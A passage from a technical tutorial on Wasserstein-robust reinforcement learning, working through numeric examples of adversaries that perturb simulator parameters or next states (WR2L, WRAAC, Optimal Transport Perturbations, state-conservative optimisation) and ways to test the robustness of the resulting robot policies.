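Take two settings with H₀ = diag(2, 8), g = (1, 2) and ε = 0.02:

- H₀⁻¹g = (1/2, 2/8) = (0.5, 0.25).
- gᵀH₀⁻¹g = 1×0.5 + 2×0.25 = 1.
- The square root is √0.04 = 0.2, so the target is φ₀ − (0.1, 0.05).
- The cost is ½(2×0.1² + 8×0.05²) = 0.02, exactly the budget.

The linear approximation predicts that the return will fall by 1×0.1 + 2×0.05 = 0.2. The second setting affects the return twice as much as the first, but the adversary moves it only half as far because the same change uses four times as much of the budget. An adversary that ignored H₀ and moved along −g until the budget ran out would stop at φ₀ − (0.034, 0.069), for a predicted fall of only 0.17.

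Multiplying by H₀⁻¹ also makes the target independent of the units of φ. Recording a mass in grams instead of kilograms changes g and H₀ in ways that cancel, so the adversary chooses the same machine. The units of the *state* still matter, as they did when we chose the ground cost.

### Stepping towards the target

The return is not really linear, so WR2L moves only part of the way:

φⱼ₊₁ = φⱼ + α(φ* − φⱼ), with α between 0 and 1.

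It then estimates a new gradient and computes a new target. This is a *conditional-gradient* or Frank-Wolfe method, which repeatedly minimises a linear approximation over the whole allowed set and moves towards the minimiser. An ellipsoid is convex, so every point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed. The adversary starts at φ₀ and so never leaves the ellipsoid, which means the program doesn't need to move it back inside.

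In the example, a step of α = ½ leads to φ₀ − (0.05, 0.025). Suppose the gradient there is (2, 0). The new target is then φ₀ − (0.141, 0), and another half step leads to φ₀ − (0.096, 0.0125), which uses about half the budget. The target is always measured from φ₀, because if the ellipsoid were centred on the current settings instead, many small allowed steps could produce a machine far from the reference.

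In *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018) analyse a method of this form that estimates gradients from function values alone. They measure progress by the Frank-Wolfe gap, gᵀ(φⱼ − φ*), which is the largest decrease possible under the linear approximation. The gap was 0.2 at the start of the example. When the function is not convex, the number of function evaluations needed to reduce the expected gap to δ grows in proportion to d/δ⁴, where d is the number of settings, so halving the gap can take 16 times as many evaluations.

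Their theorem assumes a smooth function and a fixed step of 1/√N over N iterations. Abdullah and colleagues instead choose the step size α with the Wolfe conditions, which require the return to fall enough and its slope to flatten enough, so the theorem doesn't cover WR2L as they describe it. Contact with the ground can also make the return discontinuous, which breaks the smoothness assumption.

The adversary can reach a gap of zero without finding the worst machine. A policy trained on the default pole may do best at that length and worse with a shorter or longer pole. The gradient at φ₀ is then close to zero, and its estimate is mostly noise. The size of g cancels out of the formula for the target, so a gradient of (0.001, 0.002) sends the adversary towards the same far point as a gradient of (1, 2). Noise may therefore send it towards the longer pole when the shorter one is worse. The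 search then ends at a milder machine, and the computed worst-case return is too high. Starting the search from several points in the ellipsoid reduces this risk.

### Estimating the gradient

Simulators for reinforcement learning often provide no derivatives with respect to their settings. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, describe the common ones as non-differentiable but easy to run in parallel. WR2L needs only the total reward from simulated runs of the policy, called *rollouts*. It adds random changes ξ to the settings, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and uses

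g ≈ (1/σ²) E[ ξ R(φ + ξ) ].

Changes that lead to high returns get more weight in this average, so it points in the direction in which the return rises. It exactly equals the gradient of a smoothed return, which is the average of R over random settings around φ. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi bound the difference between this gradient and the true gradient by ½σL(d+3)^1.5, where L limits how fast the true gradient changes. For 21 settings (d = 21) and σ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.59L.

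Smoothing can help the adversary find harmful changes. Suppose a walking robot gets a return of 1,000 if the ground friction is above 0.5, but slips and gets 100 if the friction is lower. At a friction of 0.52 the ordinary derivative is zero, so an adversary that relied on it would leave the friction unchanged. With σ = 0.05, the smoothed return has a slope of about 6,600 per unit of friction, so the adversary lowers the friction.

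The formula's weakness is its variance. Suppose the return is about 100, the true gradient is (1, 2) and σ = 0.01. Each sample then multiplies a return of 100 by ξ/σ², so each coordinate of the estimate has a standard deviation of about 100/0.01 = 10,000. Reducing this to 0.3 would take about a billion rollouts. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) notes that such an estimate can become arbitrarily large as σ shrinks, and that the usual remedy is to subtract the value at the unperturbed point:

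g ≈ (1/σ²) E[ ξ (R(φ + ξ) − R(φ)) ].

The subtraction doesn't change the expected value because ξ averages to zero. If the rollouts have no randomness, the standard deviations fall to about 2.4 and 3, and using 100 rollouts reduces them to 0.24 and 0.3. Random rollouts partly undo this reduction because the program also divides their noise by σ. Using the same random numbers in both simulators helps, and so does a larger σ, although a larger σ also increases the smoothing.

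Changing one setting at a time is better still when the return is roughly linear near φ. With 21 settings, 22 rollouts without noise give the gradient of a linear return exactly. With random changes, 22 rollouts, one of them at φ, give an estimate whose typical error is about as large as the gradient. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed number of samples. Random changes make more sense when the return has jumps.

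The amount of simulation adds up because the adversary's gradient depends on the policy and must be estimated again as the policy changes. If each estimate takes 22 rollouts of 1,000 steps, and the adversary makes ten updates for each of 500 policy updates, the adversary's updates use 110 million simulated steps.

### Estimating H₀

WR2L also estimates H₀ from random changes:

H₀ ≈ E[ W(φ₀ + ξ) ( ξξᵀ/σ⁴ − I/σ² ) ]

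where I is the identity matrix. The program needs single simulated steps from the pairs in the pool for this, not whole rollouts. It also does the work only once, since neither φ₀ nor the pool depends on the current policy.

The formula follows from a second-order version of Stein's identity, a result about averages over normal distributions. We can check it with one setting and W = ½hξ². Since ξ⁴ averages to 3σ⁴, the expected value is ½h(3 − 1) = h, which is correct. Without the identity matrix in the formula, it would be 1.5h. *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) works out this bias for quadratic functions of several variables. Leaving out the identity matrix would turn diag(2, 8) into diag(7, 13), and the adversary would use only about half of its real budget.

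Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, call this formula the one-point Stein estimator and leave it out of their tests because its error is much higher than the alternatives'. This objection is weaker for W than it would be for the return, because their two-point version subtracts the function's value at the unperturbed point, and W(φ₀) is already zero. The two versions are therefore the same for a deterministic simulator.

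The variance is still large. Suppose there are 21 settings and W is quadratic with H₀ = hI. Each diagonal entry of a one-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 18.4h, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 34,000 altered simulators. Subtracting the average of the sampled W values, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, cuts this to about 3,400. They also reuse samples from earlier iterations, but that doesn't help when the matrix needs to be estimated only once.

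With a deterministic simulator, H₀ takes much less computation to find. The program changes one setting at a time and records how each next state moves, which gives J at every pair in the pool. It then computes H₀ as 2E[JᵀJ]. This takes 21 altered simulators and the reference. Qiu and colleagues warn that finite differences need on the order of d² evaluations, but that applies to a general function, whereas H₀ depends only on first derivatives of the next state. The result also can't have negative eigenvalues, because ΔᵀJᵀJΔ is a squared length.

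Shin and colleagues compute J in this way and point out that the same step can be a much larger relative change for one setting than for another. A step of 0.001 changes a friction coefficient by roughly 0.2% but a motor gain by only 0.001%. They therefore make each step proportional to the range in which they expect the setting to lie. The random changes ξ need to be scaled the same way, since a single σ could be far too large for one setting and too small for another.

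### Settings that the pool can't tell apart

If some combination of parameter changes has no effect on any pair in the pool, H₀ has no inverse and the ellipsoid extends forever in that direction. For the sliding block, suppose every pair in the pool has u = 2v. Raising the mass from 1 to 1.5 and lowering the damping from 1 to 0.5 then leaves every next velocity in the pool unchanged, since (2v − 0.5v)/1.5 = v.

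So the adversary can make this change without using any of its budget, which makes it too strong here. A trained policy may let the block coast, which never happens in the pool. From a speed of 2, the reference block slows to 1.8 in one step, while the altered one slows only to 1.93.

Shin and colleagues discuss the same two settings and explain that, to separate them, the motion has to alternate between strong acceleration, which reveals the mass, and steady speed, which reveals the damping. Faster, more energetic motion may not be enough. They design trajectories that separate every setting at some point, and report errors in the estimated settings 39.6% lower on average than with the best earlier method for choosing informative motions. A designer could also fill WR2L's pool with such trajectories. *ASID* (2024) describes a related method, which seeks out states where the next state is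 very sensitive to the unknown settings. Adding these states to the pool makes H₀ larger, so the same ε gives a smaller ellipsoid and the designer has to choose the budget again.

A nearly singular H₀ lets the adversary move a setting very far without any warning. With H₀ = diag(2, 0.0002), g = (1, 0.01) and ε = 0.02, the target is φ₀ − (0.1, 10). The second setting barely affects the return, but it moves by 10, which could make a mass negative. The program can detect this before training by computing √(2ε(H₀⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), the furthest that setting i can move within the ellipsoid. In the earlier example with H₀ = diag(2, 8), these distances are 0.14 and 0.07.

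The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity to H₀, which Qiu and colleagues also need for their inverse. Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry changes the target to about φ₀ − (0.14, 0.03). This always shrinks the ellipsoid, so adding too much makes the adversary too weak. It also makes the result depend on the units of φ again, so each setting should first be divided by its tolerance. Limiting each setting to its tolerance instead is easier to interpret. The closed-form target no longer applies, but minimizing a linear function over the remaining set is a small convex problem, and the Frank-Wolfe steps work as before.

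Random estimates of H₀ can have negative eigenvalues, which is worse than being singular. The true H₀ has none, because W has a minimum at φ₀, but with 21 equally important settings and only 1,000 altered simulators, the one-point estimate would almost certainly have some. The quantity gᵀH₀⁻¹g may then be negative, and the target would contain the square root of a negative number.

That failure is obvious, but the formula can also give a wrong target when the value is positive. Suppose the true matrix is diag(2, 8), the estimate is diag(2, −1), and g = (3, 1). The formula gives φ₀ + (−0.16, 0.11), which moves the second setting in the direction that *raises* the return and uses more than three times the budget when measured with the true matrix. The approximate constraint also no longer describes a convex set, so a step towards the target may leave the set. A program that uses random estimates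 should replace negative eigenvalues with small positive ones before inverting the matrix.

### A budget too large for the expansion

The Taylor expansion is accurate only near φ₀. For example, a push accelerates a block of mass m in proportion to 1/m. If the reference mass is 1, changing it to m shifts the next velocity by an amount proportional to 1/m − 1. The expansion replaces this with 1 − m, which is close only when m is near 1.

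| | Lowest mass | Highest mass |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor constraint | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual Wasserstein constraint | 0.67 | 2 |

The adversary is too strong when it lowers the mass and too weak when it raises it. At a mass of 0.5, the actual shift is 1 rather than 0.5, so W is four times the budget. If the allowed shift were 1.2, the ellipsoid would include negative masses, while the actual constraint would exclude any mass below 0.45.

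Smoothing adds another error to the random estimate of H₀, because the estimate measures the average curvature of W around φ₀ rather than the curvature at φ₀. For this block and σ = 0.1, the estimate is about 20% too high, so the adversary's reach is about 9% too short.

Using 1/m as the setting would make the expansion exact in this example. A more general safeguard is to compute W at the adversary's chosen settings, which requires only single steps from the pool. If W exceeds ε, the program can move the settings back towards φ₀ until W is at most ε. This catches an adversary that is too strong, but doesn't recover the harmful machines that the ellipsoid excluded.

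Physical settings also have to be consistent with each other. Sobanbabu and colleagues explain that a rigid body's mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia can belong to a real object only if a certain matrix built from them is positive definite. The ellipsoid doesn't include this condition, so an adversary that controls these quantities separately could choose a body that can't exist. Sobanbabu and colleagues describe the body with ten other numbers, any values of which give a possible object. WR2L's φ could use the same numbers.

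### Noise in the simulator

If the simulator is random, the program usually has to estimate each Wasserstein distance from samples, and two samples from the same distribution rarely match. Suppose the next state has a single coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One draw from each of two identical models gives an average squared gap of 0.02, although the true W2 is zero. More draws reduce this error, but slowly when the state has many coordinates.

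The effect depends on how the program uses the estimate. If it compares the sampled distance directly with a budget of 0.01, even the reference model appears to exceed the budget, so the adversary can't change the parameters at all. A constant error affects the random estimate of H₀ less, because the error is multiplied by ξξᵀ/σ⁴ − I/σ², which averages to zero. *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* likewise shows that independent noise with mean zero changes only the variance.

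That variance can be very large, though. With σ = 0.01, a constant error of 0.02 adds a standard deviation of about 280 to each diagonal entry of a one-sample estimate. Qiu and colleagues' remedy, subtracting the average W, removes a constant error, so it is much more useful for noisy simulators than for deterministic ones. If the settings affect the amount of noise, the sampling error changes with φ and can bias H₀ in either direction.

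Running both simulators with the same random numbers avoids much of this. It pairs each outcome of one model with an outcome of the other. This pairing is a coupling, so the average squared gap between paired outcomes is never below the true W2 squared. The gap is zero when the models are identical. When the simulator adds noise that doesn't depend on φ, the pairing is optimal, so the estimate is exact. Otherwise the estimate overstates the distance, which makes the adversary somewhat too weak.

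### Changes that no parameter represents

The most serious limitation, which remains even if the program computes everything perfectly, is that the adversary can only change the simulator's parameters φ. On a real robot, a gearbox may have play in it, a leg may bend, or a command may reach the motor late. If no entry of φ produces such an effect, the adversary can't produce it either, however large ε is, so the policy isn't trained to handle it. The computed worst-case return may then be higher than the real one.

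Sobanbabu and colleagues describe such an effect in legged robots. Simulators typically deliver whatever torque the policy requests up to a fixed limit, but real motors fall short well before that limit. They model the delivered torque as κ·tanh(τ/κ), where τ is the requested torque and κ depends on the joint. With κ = 20, a motor delivers only about 15 units of torque when the policy requests 20. Without κ in the simulator, an adversary could imitate some of the loss with extra mass or friction, but these would also affect the robot at low torque. Once κ is added to the simulator as a parameter, WR2L can include it in φ.

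Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, criticise methods that search a finite collection of models, because the worst model may lie between those tested. WR2L searches a continuous range of settings, so it doesn't have this gap. Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, takes a collection of simulators and gives more weight to those where the policy does badly, with a KL limit on the weights. For two equally likely simulators with returns of 900 and 600, a KL budget of about 0.19 lets the weight on the worse one rise from 50% to 80%, which lowers the average return from 750 to 660.

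RAPO also has a network that sets how strongly training emphasises bad next states, within a second KL limit. But RAPO draws those next states from the simulators in the collection, so it can't produce an outcome that none of them produces. If every simulator has a perfect gearbox, RAPO, like WR2L, can't train the policy to handle an imperfect one.

An engineer can look for missing effects by fitting φ to recorded motion from the real machine. Suppose the default simulator is off by 0.08 per step and the best settings only reduce this to 0.06. Most of the error then comes from something outside φ, and the adversary can't reproduce it even with a larger budget. A close fit is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because Shin and colleagues show that errors in different settings can offset one another in the recorded motion, and other kinds of error could be masked in the same way. The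 engineer should therefore repeat the comparison on movements not used in the fit.

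## Large problems, second route: an adversary that moves the next state

WR2L needs a simulator with adjustable settings, and its adversary can produce only the errors that those settings represent. Another family of methods avoids both restrictions by having the adversary replace the next state from the reference dynamics with a nearby state that is worse for the agent. This adversary can imitate a worn gearbox or a gust of wind without a model of either, as long as the effect on the next state is within the adversary's budget.

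### From a choice of distribution to a shift

The dual form of the robust Bellman equation already contains this adversary. For a given penalty weight λ, the adversary moves each next state x drawn from the reference distribution to the state y that minimises V(y) + λd(x,y). For a robot with 17 coordinates, the program therefore searches for 17 numbers for each x instead of a distribution over a 17-dimensional space.

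Suppose the state is a single number, V has a slope of 3 around the next state, and the budget limits W2 squared to 0.01. If the adversary lowers the next state by u, the value falls by 3u and the adversary incurs a penalty of λu². It minimises −3u + λu² by choosing u = 3/(2λ). The budget allows a steady shift of 0.1, so λ must be 15, and the expected next-state value falls by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A program that used λ = 10 or λ = 30 would compute a fall of 0.325 or 0.375, so a wrong λ again makes the estimate too cautious.

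### WRAAC: searching for the worst next state

In 2020, Hou and colleagues built this adversary into an actor-critic algorithm called WRAAC. Actor-critic algorithms train a *critic* network, which estimates the value of each state, together with an *actor* network, which is the policy. WRAAC's ground cost is half the squared distance, ½|y−x|², and its budget δ limits the average of that cost. A limit of 0.01 on W2 squared therefore corresponds to δ = 0.005, and the Lagrange multiplier in the example doubles to 30.

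The original algorithm minimises costs. In terms of rewards, each training step works as follows:

1. The actor takes an action, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state x.
2. Starting near x, the program follows the gradient of V(y) + ½λ|y−x|² downhill to find a harmful next state y.
3. It raises λ if the average of ½|y−x|² exceeds δ and lowers λ if the average is below δ.
4. It trains the critic towards r + γ( V(y) + ½λ|y−x|² − λδ ), and makes the action more likely if this target exceeds the critic's estimate for the current state.

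The search in step 2 can stop at a local minimum. If λ is larger than the strongest downward curvature of V, the function being minimized has only one minimum, so this can't happen. A smaller budget usually means a larger λ, and Hou and colleagues recommend a small budget when the designer doesn't know how much robustness the task needs.

The paper also gives a shortcut that replaces the search with a single step. Written in terms of rewards, the step is y = x − ∇V(x)/λ. With a slope of 3 and λ = 30, this gives the correct shift of 0.1, but it is exact only where the slope is constant. The published formula has the wrong sign for a method that minimises cost, so it moves the next state somewhere better for the agent. The published update for λ also has the wrong sign, so it raises λ when the shift is already too small. Anyone who programs WRAAC from the paper has to reverse both signs.

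The average in step 3 is over all the next states that could follow a given state and action. WRAAC estimates it by Monte Carlo, repeating the action n times from the same state and averaging the results. When it updates the actor and the critic, it does this for m different actions. The method requires returning to exactly the same state, which is easy in most simulators but rarely possible on a real machine. Hou and colleagues suggest m = n = 1 in practice, for faster convergence. The update for λ then compares a single shift with the budget, which doesn't show whether the average shift over all possible next states is within the limit.

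The WRAAC experiment used the cart and pole with δ = 3, a very large budget. The search for y started from a shift of 2.9 in the pole's velocity, while an ordinary push in this task changes that velocity by about 0.3 per step. The WRAAC policy kept the pole up longer than an ordinary actor-critic policy when the pushing force was far above its default of 10, and did equally well when the force changed little. Both policies failed abruptly once the pole's mass exceeded 1.25, compared with a default of 0.1. This is weak evidence for the method because it comes from one simple task and one budget.

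### Optimal Transport Perturbations: training a network to make the shift

The method of Queeney and colleagues trains a neural network to shift next states, so the program doesn't need a new search for every transition. It rests on a theorem about functions g that send each state to another state. According to the theorem, the worst expected value over the ball equals

min over g of E[ V(g(ŝ')) ] subject to E[ d(ŝ', g(ŝ')) ] ≤ ε,

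where ŝ' is the next state under the reference dynamics. The theorem assumes that V is lower semicontinuous, that V has a finite expected size under the reference, and that an optimal transport plan exists. These are mild conditions. Neural networks give continuous value functions, and a plan exists whenever the possible next states form a compact set.

They are not quite enough, however, because g sends each state to a single destination and can't split probability between two. In the earlier three-state example, the adversary lowered the value from 10 to 9 by moving 10% of the probability from state 2 to state 0. A function has to move all of it or none, and only none is within the budget, so the value stays at 10. The proof picks any best destination at the optimal λ and assumes these choices use exactly the right amount of budget, which can fail when two destinations tie.

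The theorem does hold in two important cases. If V and the ground cost are convex, splitting doesn't help the adversary, because moving all the probability to the average destination costs no more and does at least as much harm. If the reference spreads its next states continuously, g can imitate a split by moving some outcomes a long way and leaving their close neighbours alone. But with a deterministic simulator and a sharp drop in value nearby, an adversary that can only shift states is weaker than the full Wasserstein adversary, so the computed worst-case value is too high. Queeney and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, all with deterministic dynamics.

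The perturbation network takes the state s, the action a and the observed next state ŝ', and outputs a percentage change δ for each coordinate. The imagined next state is

s' = s + (ŝ' − s)(1 + δ).

If a joint moves from 1.0 to 1.2 and δ is 0.02, the joint ends at 1.204 in the imagined transition. The whole shift is measured in percentage terms, as the average of δ² over the coordinates. The typical change in the experiments was 2%, so the limit on this average was 0.0004.

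The theorem gives every state-action pair its own budget, but the program averages the cost over the *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions. The network can therefore make larger changes to some transitions if it makes smaller ones elsewhere. Queeney and colleagues clip each change at 4% to keep training stable. If the network concentrates its budget as much as possible, it can make 4% changes to only a quarter of the coordinates it processes and none to the rest.

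Each update starts with a batch of transitions from the buffer. The program first adjusts the perturbation network to lower V at the imagined next states, with a penalty that grows while the average cost is above the budget. It then trains the critic towards r + γV(s'), and finally improves the policy using the updated critic.

The method is also designed for tasks with safety limits, such as a maximum joint speed. A second critic estimates future violations, and a second perturbation network moves the next state to increase them. The two perturbation networks may move the same next state in opposite directions. The agent therefore guards against the lowest reward and the most violations separately, even if no single machine could produce both.

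The imagined next states affect only the training of the networks. The robot continues from the real ŝ', so the agent gathers all its data in the unaltered environment. An engineer can therefore train on a real machine without an adversary disturbing it. In the tests, this approach led to fewer safety violations during training than an adversary that interfered with the robot's actions.

Queeney and colleagues point out that a network that exceeds its budget only adds robustness and doesn't reduce safety. It may lower the return, however, by making the agent too cautious. A poorly trained network is a greater safety concern because it may miss the harmful shifts, in which case the critic overestimates the policy's worst-case performance.

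### A penalty on steep values

When the budget is small, V is nearly linear over the distance the adversary can move the next state. An adversary with a budget of ε on W2 squared then lowers the value by about √ε times the length of V's gradient. Training against this adversary is therefore much like ordinary training with a penalty wherever the value function is steep.

This changes which actions look best. Suppose action A leads to a state with value 10 and slope 3, and action B leads to one with value 9.8 and slope 0.5. An ordinary agent prefers A. If the adversary can shift the state by 0.1, the values fall to 9.7 and 9.75, so the robust agent prefers B. Similarly, a robot near a ledge would walk a little further from the edge, where a slip matters less.

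Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, use this penalty directly. Their adversary picks the worst state in a fixed box around each next state, where every coordinate may change by up to ε. If V is nearly straight inside the box, the worst value is

V(s) − ε( |∂V/∂s₁| + |∂V/∂s₂| + … ).

For slopes of 3 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. An adversary limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.1 could lower the value by only about 0.32, because it couldn't move both coordinates by the full 0.1. The program needs only the critic's gradient, so there is no multiplier λ to adjust and no second network to train.

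A fixed limit on how far each next state can move differs from a Wasserstein ball. Kuang and colleagues prove that the two give the same worst case for a single observed next state if V and the ground cost are convex. They also state that the two agree whenever the dynamics are deterministic, which is too strong, as an earlier example shows. The pole in that example fell if the next state landed 0.5 away from the prediction, and a Wasserstein adversary with a budget of 0.01 on W2 squared sent 4% of the outcomes that far, whereas an adversary limited to shifts of 0.1 could not make the pole fall.

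With random dynamics, a fixed limit on each shift also stops the adversary from making larger shifts where they would lower the value most. If two next states are equally likely, and V has a slope of 3 at one and is flat at the other, a limit of 0.1 on each shift lets the adversary lower the expected value by 0.15. A W2 adversary with the matching budget leaves the flat outcome unchanged, shifts the steep one by 0.14 and lowers the expected value by 0.21.

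Kuang and colleagues chose ε = 0.005, in normalised coordinates, by trying several values on a simulated hopping robot, and then used it for all their tasks. Values from 0.001 to 0.005 worked about equally well, but 0.01 or more reduced the return in the original simulator. They suggest starting the search at a value where the penalty is about 0.5% of the ordinary objective. In a comparison with domain randomisation, policies trained with either mass or friction randomised performed poorly when the other changed. The state-conservative policies performed better under these changes, although neither mass nor friction had been randomised in their training.

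### How a small shift adds up

In the example with a slope of 3, the adversary lowered the next-state value by 0.3. If it does this at every step and γ = 0.99, the total loss is

0.99 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 29.7,

or nearly 30. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100, so a shift of 0.1 can remove almost a third of the highest possible return. About 19 of the 30 comes from the first hundred steps.

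Neufeld and Sester (2023), in *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, prove a general limit on such losses. If the reference dynamics are correct, the robust value is below the ordinary value by at most

L_r(1+γ)ε / ( (1−γ)(1−γL_P) ),

where ε is the radius of the ball in W1 or W2 (not squared), and L_r and L_P again measure how sharply the rewards and the dynamics change between neighbouring states and actions. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, so it is as useful for a robot as for a cart. If the reference may be wrong but the true dynamics lie in the ball, the same theorem allows twice the gap.

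The slope of 3 in the example arises if the reward rises by 1 per unit of the state and about 67% of any shift carries over to the next step. With a radius of 0.1, the bound is then 59.7, roughly twice the actual loss, because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. The bound requires γL_P to be below 1, so it gives no guarantee for a falling pole if small differences in the pole's angle grow by more than about 1% per step.

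Real errors rarely do as much damage as this adversary, because it picks the most harmful direction at every step. A simulator with the wrong friction shifts the next state harmfully in some situations and helpfully in others. If a shift of 0.1 hurts on half the steps and helps equally on the rest, the effects roughly cancel, but the robust value is still 29.7 lower. An engineer who bases the budget on the size of one-step prediction errors may therefore get a far too cautious policy.

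Limiting the percentage change makes the adversary weaker when the state changes slowly. If a coordinate moves by 0.05 per step, a 2% change shifts it by only 0.001. With the same slope of 3, the total loss is about 0.3 instead of 30.

### When the worst shift depends on the policy

Changing the policy changes V, which changes the worst next states. WRAAC and Optimal Transport Perturbations treat the shifted states as fixed when they update the policy. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* shows that, for problems with a finite horizon and compact spaces, this gives the right gradient if the best λ and the worst destination for each next state are unique and some stability conditions hold.

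Gradient training can oscillate when two of the adversary's moves are equally bad for the policy. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ, and its return is 10 + θ if the adversary shifts the state left and 10 − θ if it shifts the state right. The worst-case return is 10 − |θ|, which is highest at θ = 0, where the two shifts tie. When θ is slightly positive, the adversary shifts right and the gradient lowers θ, and when θ is slightly negative, the adversary shifts left and the gradient raises it. With a fixed step size, training keeps jumping from one side of zero to the other. For finite problems, the paper gives an exact method that takes all the tied worst cases into account at once and never lowers the worst-case return.

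### Learning the reference dynamics from data

The actor-critic method of Huang and colleagues learns the reference dynamics too. It first fits a *diffusion model* to recorded transitions. This network generates possible next states for a given state and action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The model stays fixed after this first stage.

In every later round, the current policy runs in the unaltered environment to collect fresh state-action pairs. For each pair, the diffusion model generates m possible next states. The program computes the W1 dual from these samples, searching the whole state space for the worst place to move each one. It uses the dual value itself as the critic's target, so it also handles adversaries that split probability between destinations. A second network, trained on the same targets, cancels the effect of random noise in the targets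 on the critic's training.

To improve the policy, the program multiplies the probability of each action by exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's robust value and τ is a temperature, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Two equally likely actions with values of 10 and 9 would become 73% and 27% likely at τ = 1. Another diffusion model learns to generate actions with these probabilities. The program also adds a little noise and sometimes picks an action uniformly at random, so the agent keeps exploring.

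Huang and colleagues prove that the robust return of the final policy approaches the best possible one. With n fresh transitions per round and d coordinates in the state and action combined, the expected gap for a W1 ball shrinks at least as fast as

n^( −2 / ((d+2)(d+3)) )

up to logarithmic factors, if the other samples are large enough. This is extremely slow. The cart and pole have four state coordinates and one action, so d = 5 and the exponent is −1/28. Halving the bound takes 2²⁸ times as much fresh data per round, or about 270 million times. The recorded data must grow even faster, roughly as n^3.3 for the cart if the smoothness parameter in the theorem is 1. The method may learn much faster than the bound suggests, but Huang and colleagues leave experiments for future work.

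The proof also depends on strong assumptions:

- From every state and action, the next state has a smooth probability density that stays above some positive constant across the whole state space. This excludes deterministic simulators, as well as any machine that can't get from one end of the state space to the other in a single step.
- The recorded data cover everything the policies do. No group of state-action pairs may be more than C times as common under the current policy as in the data, for some fixed C.
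- The fresh transitions are independent. To ensure this, the program keeps only one transition from each run and throws the rest away.
- The program finds the true minimum over next states and solves the critic's training problem exactly.

Walking robots violate the first assumption because their legs can't reach every position within one time step, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

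### Impossible states and unreliable values

Unlike WR2L, these methods don't need a simulator with adjustable settings, and they don't have to run the policy in altered simulators to find the adversary's next move. In the earlier example, WR2L's adversary used 110 million simulated steps for those runs.

The shifted state may be physically impossible. A foot may end up below the floor, or a joint may change its angle without having moved. The numbers that describe the state can also become inconsistent. Many programs record an angle by its sine and cosine, which are 0 and 1 for an angle of zero. If the adversary changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, their squares add up to 0.82 instead of 1, and no angle has that sine and cosine. WR2L avoids this problem because its simulator computes every next state from a physical model.

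The critic may also be wrong about the shifted states. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem in training from recorded data, where the critic's estimates "become guesses" once a policy chooses actions that are rare in the data. Its estimates are also guesses for next states that the agent has never visited. The adversary makes this problem worse because its search for low values leads it to states that the critic underestimates.

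The resulting errors can be large. Suppose every state is worth 10, but the critic is sometimes wrong by 1 in either direction. If the adversary can always reach a state that the critic underestimates by 1, and those errors persist during training, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the total error can grow to 0.99 × 1/0.01 = 99. The agent may never correct the mistake, because it gets data from the shifted states only if it happens to visit them. WR2L runs the policy in the altered simulator, so a low return there reflects the policy's actual performance under those dynamics.

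Methods that rely on the critic's gradient can also go wrong because a critic can estimate values well and still get their slopes wrong. If the true value is flat but the critic's estimate has a ripple of ±0.01 that repeats every 0.02 units, the estimate's slope reaches about 3, and the program would subtract as large a penalty as in the main example. Kuang and colleagues plotted a trained critic around a randomly chosen state and found it nearly straight over small distances, which supports the approach when ε is small.

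An engineer can check for both problems if the simulator can start from any chosen state, even if its physical settings are fixed. The engineer starts the simulator from a sample of shifted states, runs the policy without further shifts and records the returns. An ordinary critic, trained on the same policy without an adversary, should predict these returns. If its predictions are much too low, the robust critic is probably making similar mistakes. If the simulator rejects many of the states or immediately corrects them, the adversary is using its budget on transitions that no real machine could make.

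## Testing whether the policy is robust

Training produces a policy and an estimate of its worst-case return. The estimate is too high if the adversary missed the worst model in the ball, and it doesn't apply to models outside the ball. A test should therefore search for bad models again, without relying on the adversary from training.

### A test procedure

A sensible first check, which a program should pass before it is used on a robot, is a problem small enough to solve exactly. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* uses the coin-betting game, with ten throws to bet on. With a budget of 0.5, the learned policy bets only when the last throw had at most two heads or at least eight. With a budget of 1, it bets only when the last throw had at most one head or at least nine. The exact method gives the same policies.

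On a larger problem, the tester freezes the policy and runs it on

- the reference model, to see how much return the robust training gave up;
- a grid of changed models that covers the settings the engineer expects;
- the models that a fresh adversary finds when it trains against the frozen policy;
- changes outside the ball, such as a delayed motor or a noisy sensor.

The RRLS benchmark of Zouitine and colleagues builds its grid by dividing the range of each physical setting evenly. Three settings with ten values each give 1,000 models, few enough to test them all. With 21 settings the grid is far too large, so the tester has to draw models at random. Random draws can miss rare failures. If the policy fails on 0.1% of the range, a random sample of 1,000 models has a 37% chance of including no failures.

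The test uses a fresh adversary because it searches for failures rather than relying on random draws to find them. It should start from several points and use more simulation than the training adversary could use at each update. If it finds a model where the policy earns a return of 600, the true worst-case return is at most 600, even if training estimated a higher one.

Testing a policy against the adversary it trained with is a poor substitute for testing it under changed dynamics, because resistance to one kind of interference may not carry over to another. Zouitine and colleagues trained policies with NR-MDP, whose adversary blends its own action into the agent's. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy scored about 10,990 against its training adversary. When they instead changed the robot's masses and the ground's friction, it scored 1,389 on average and −819 in the worst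 case.

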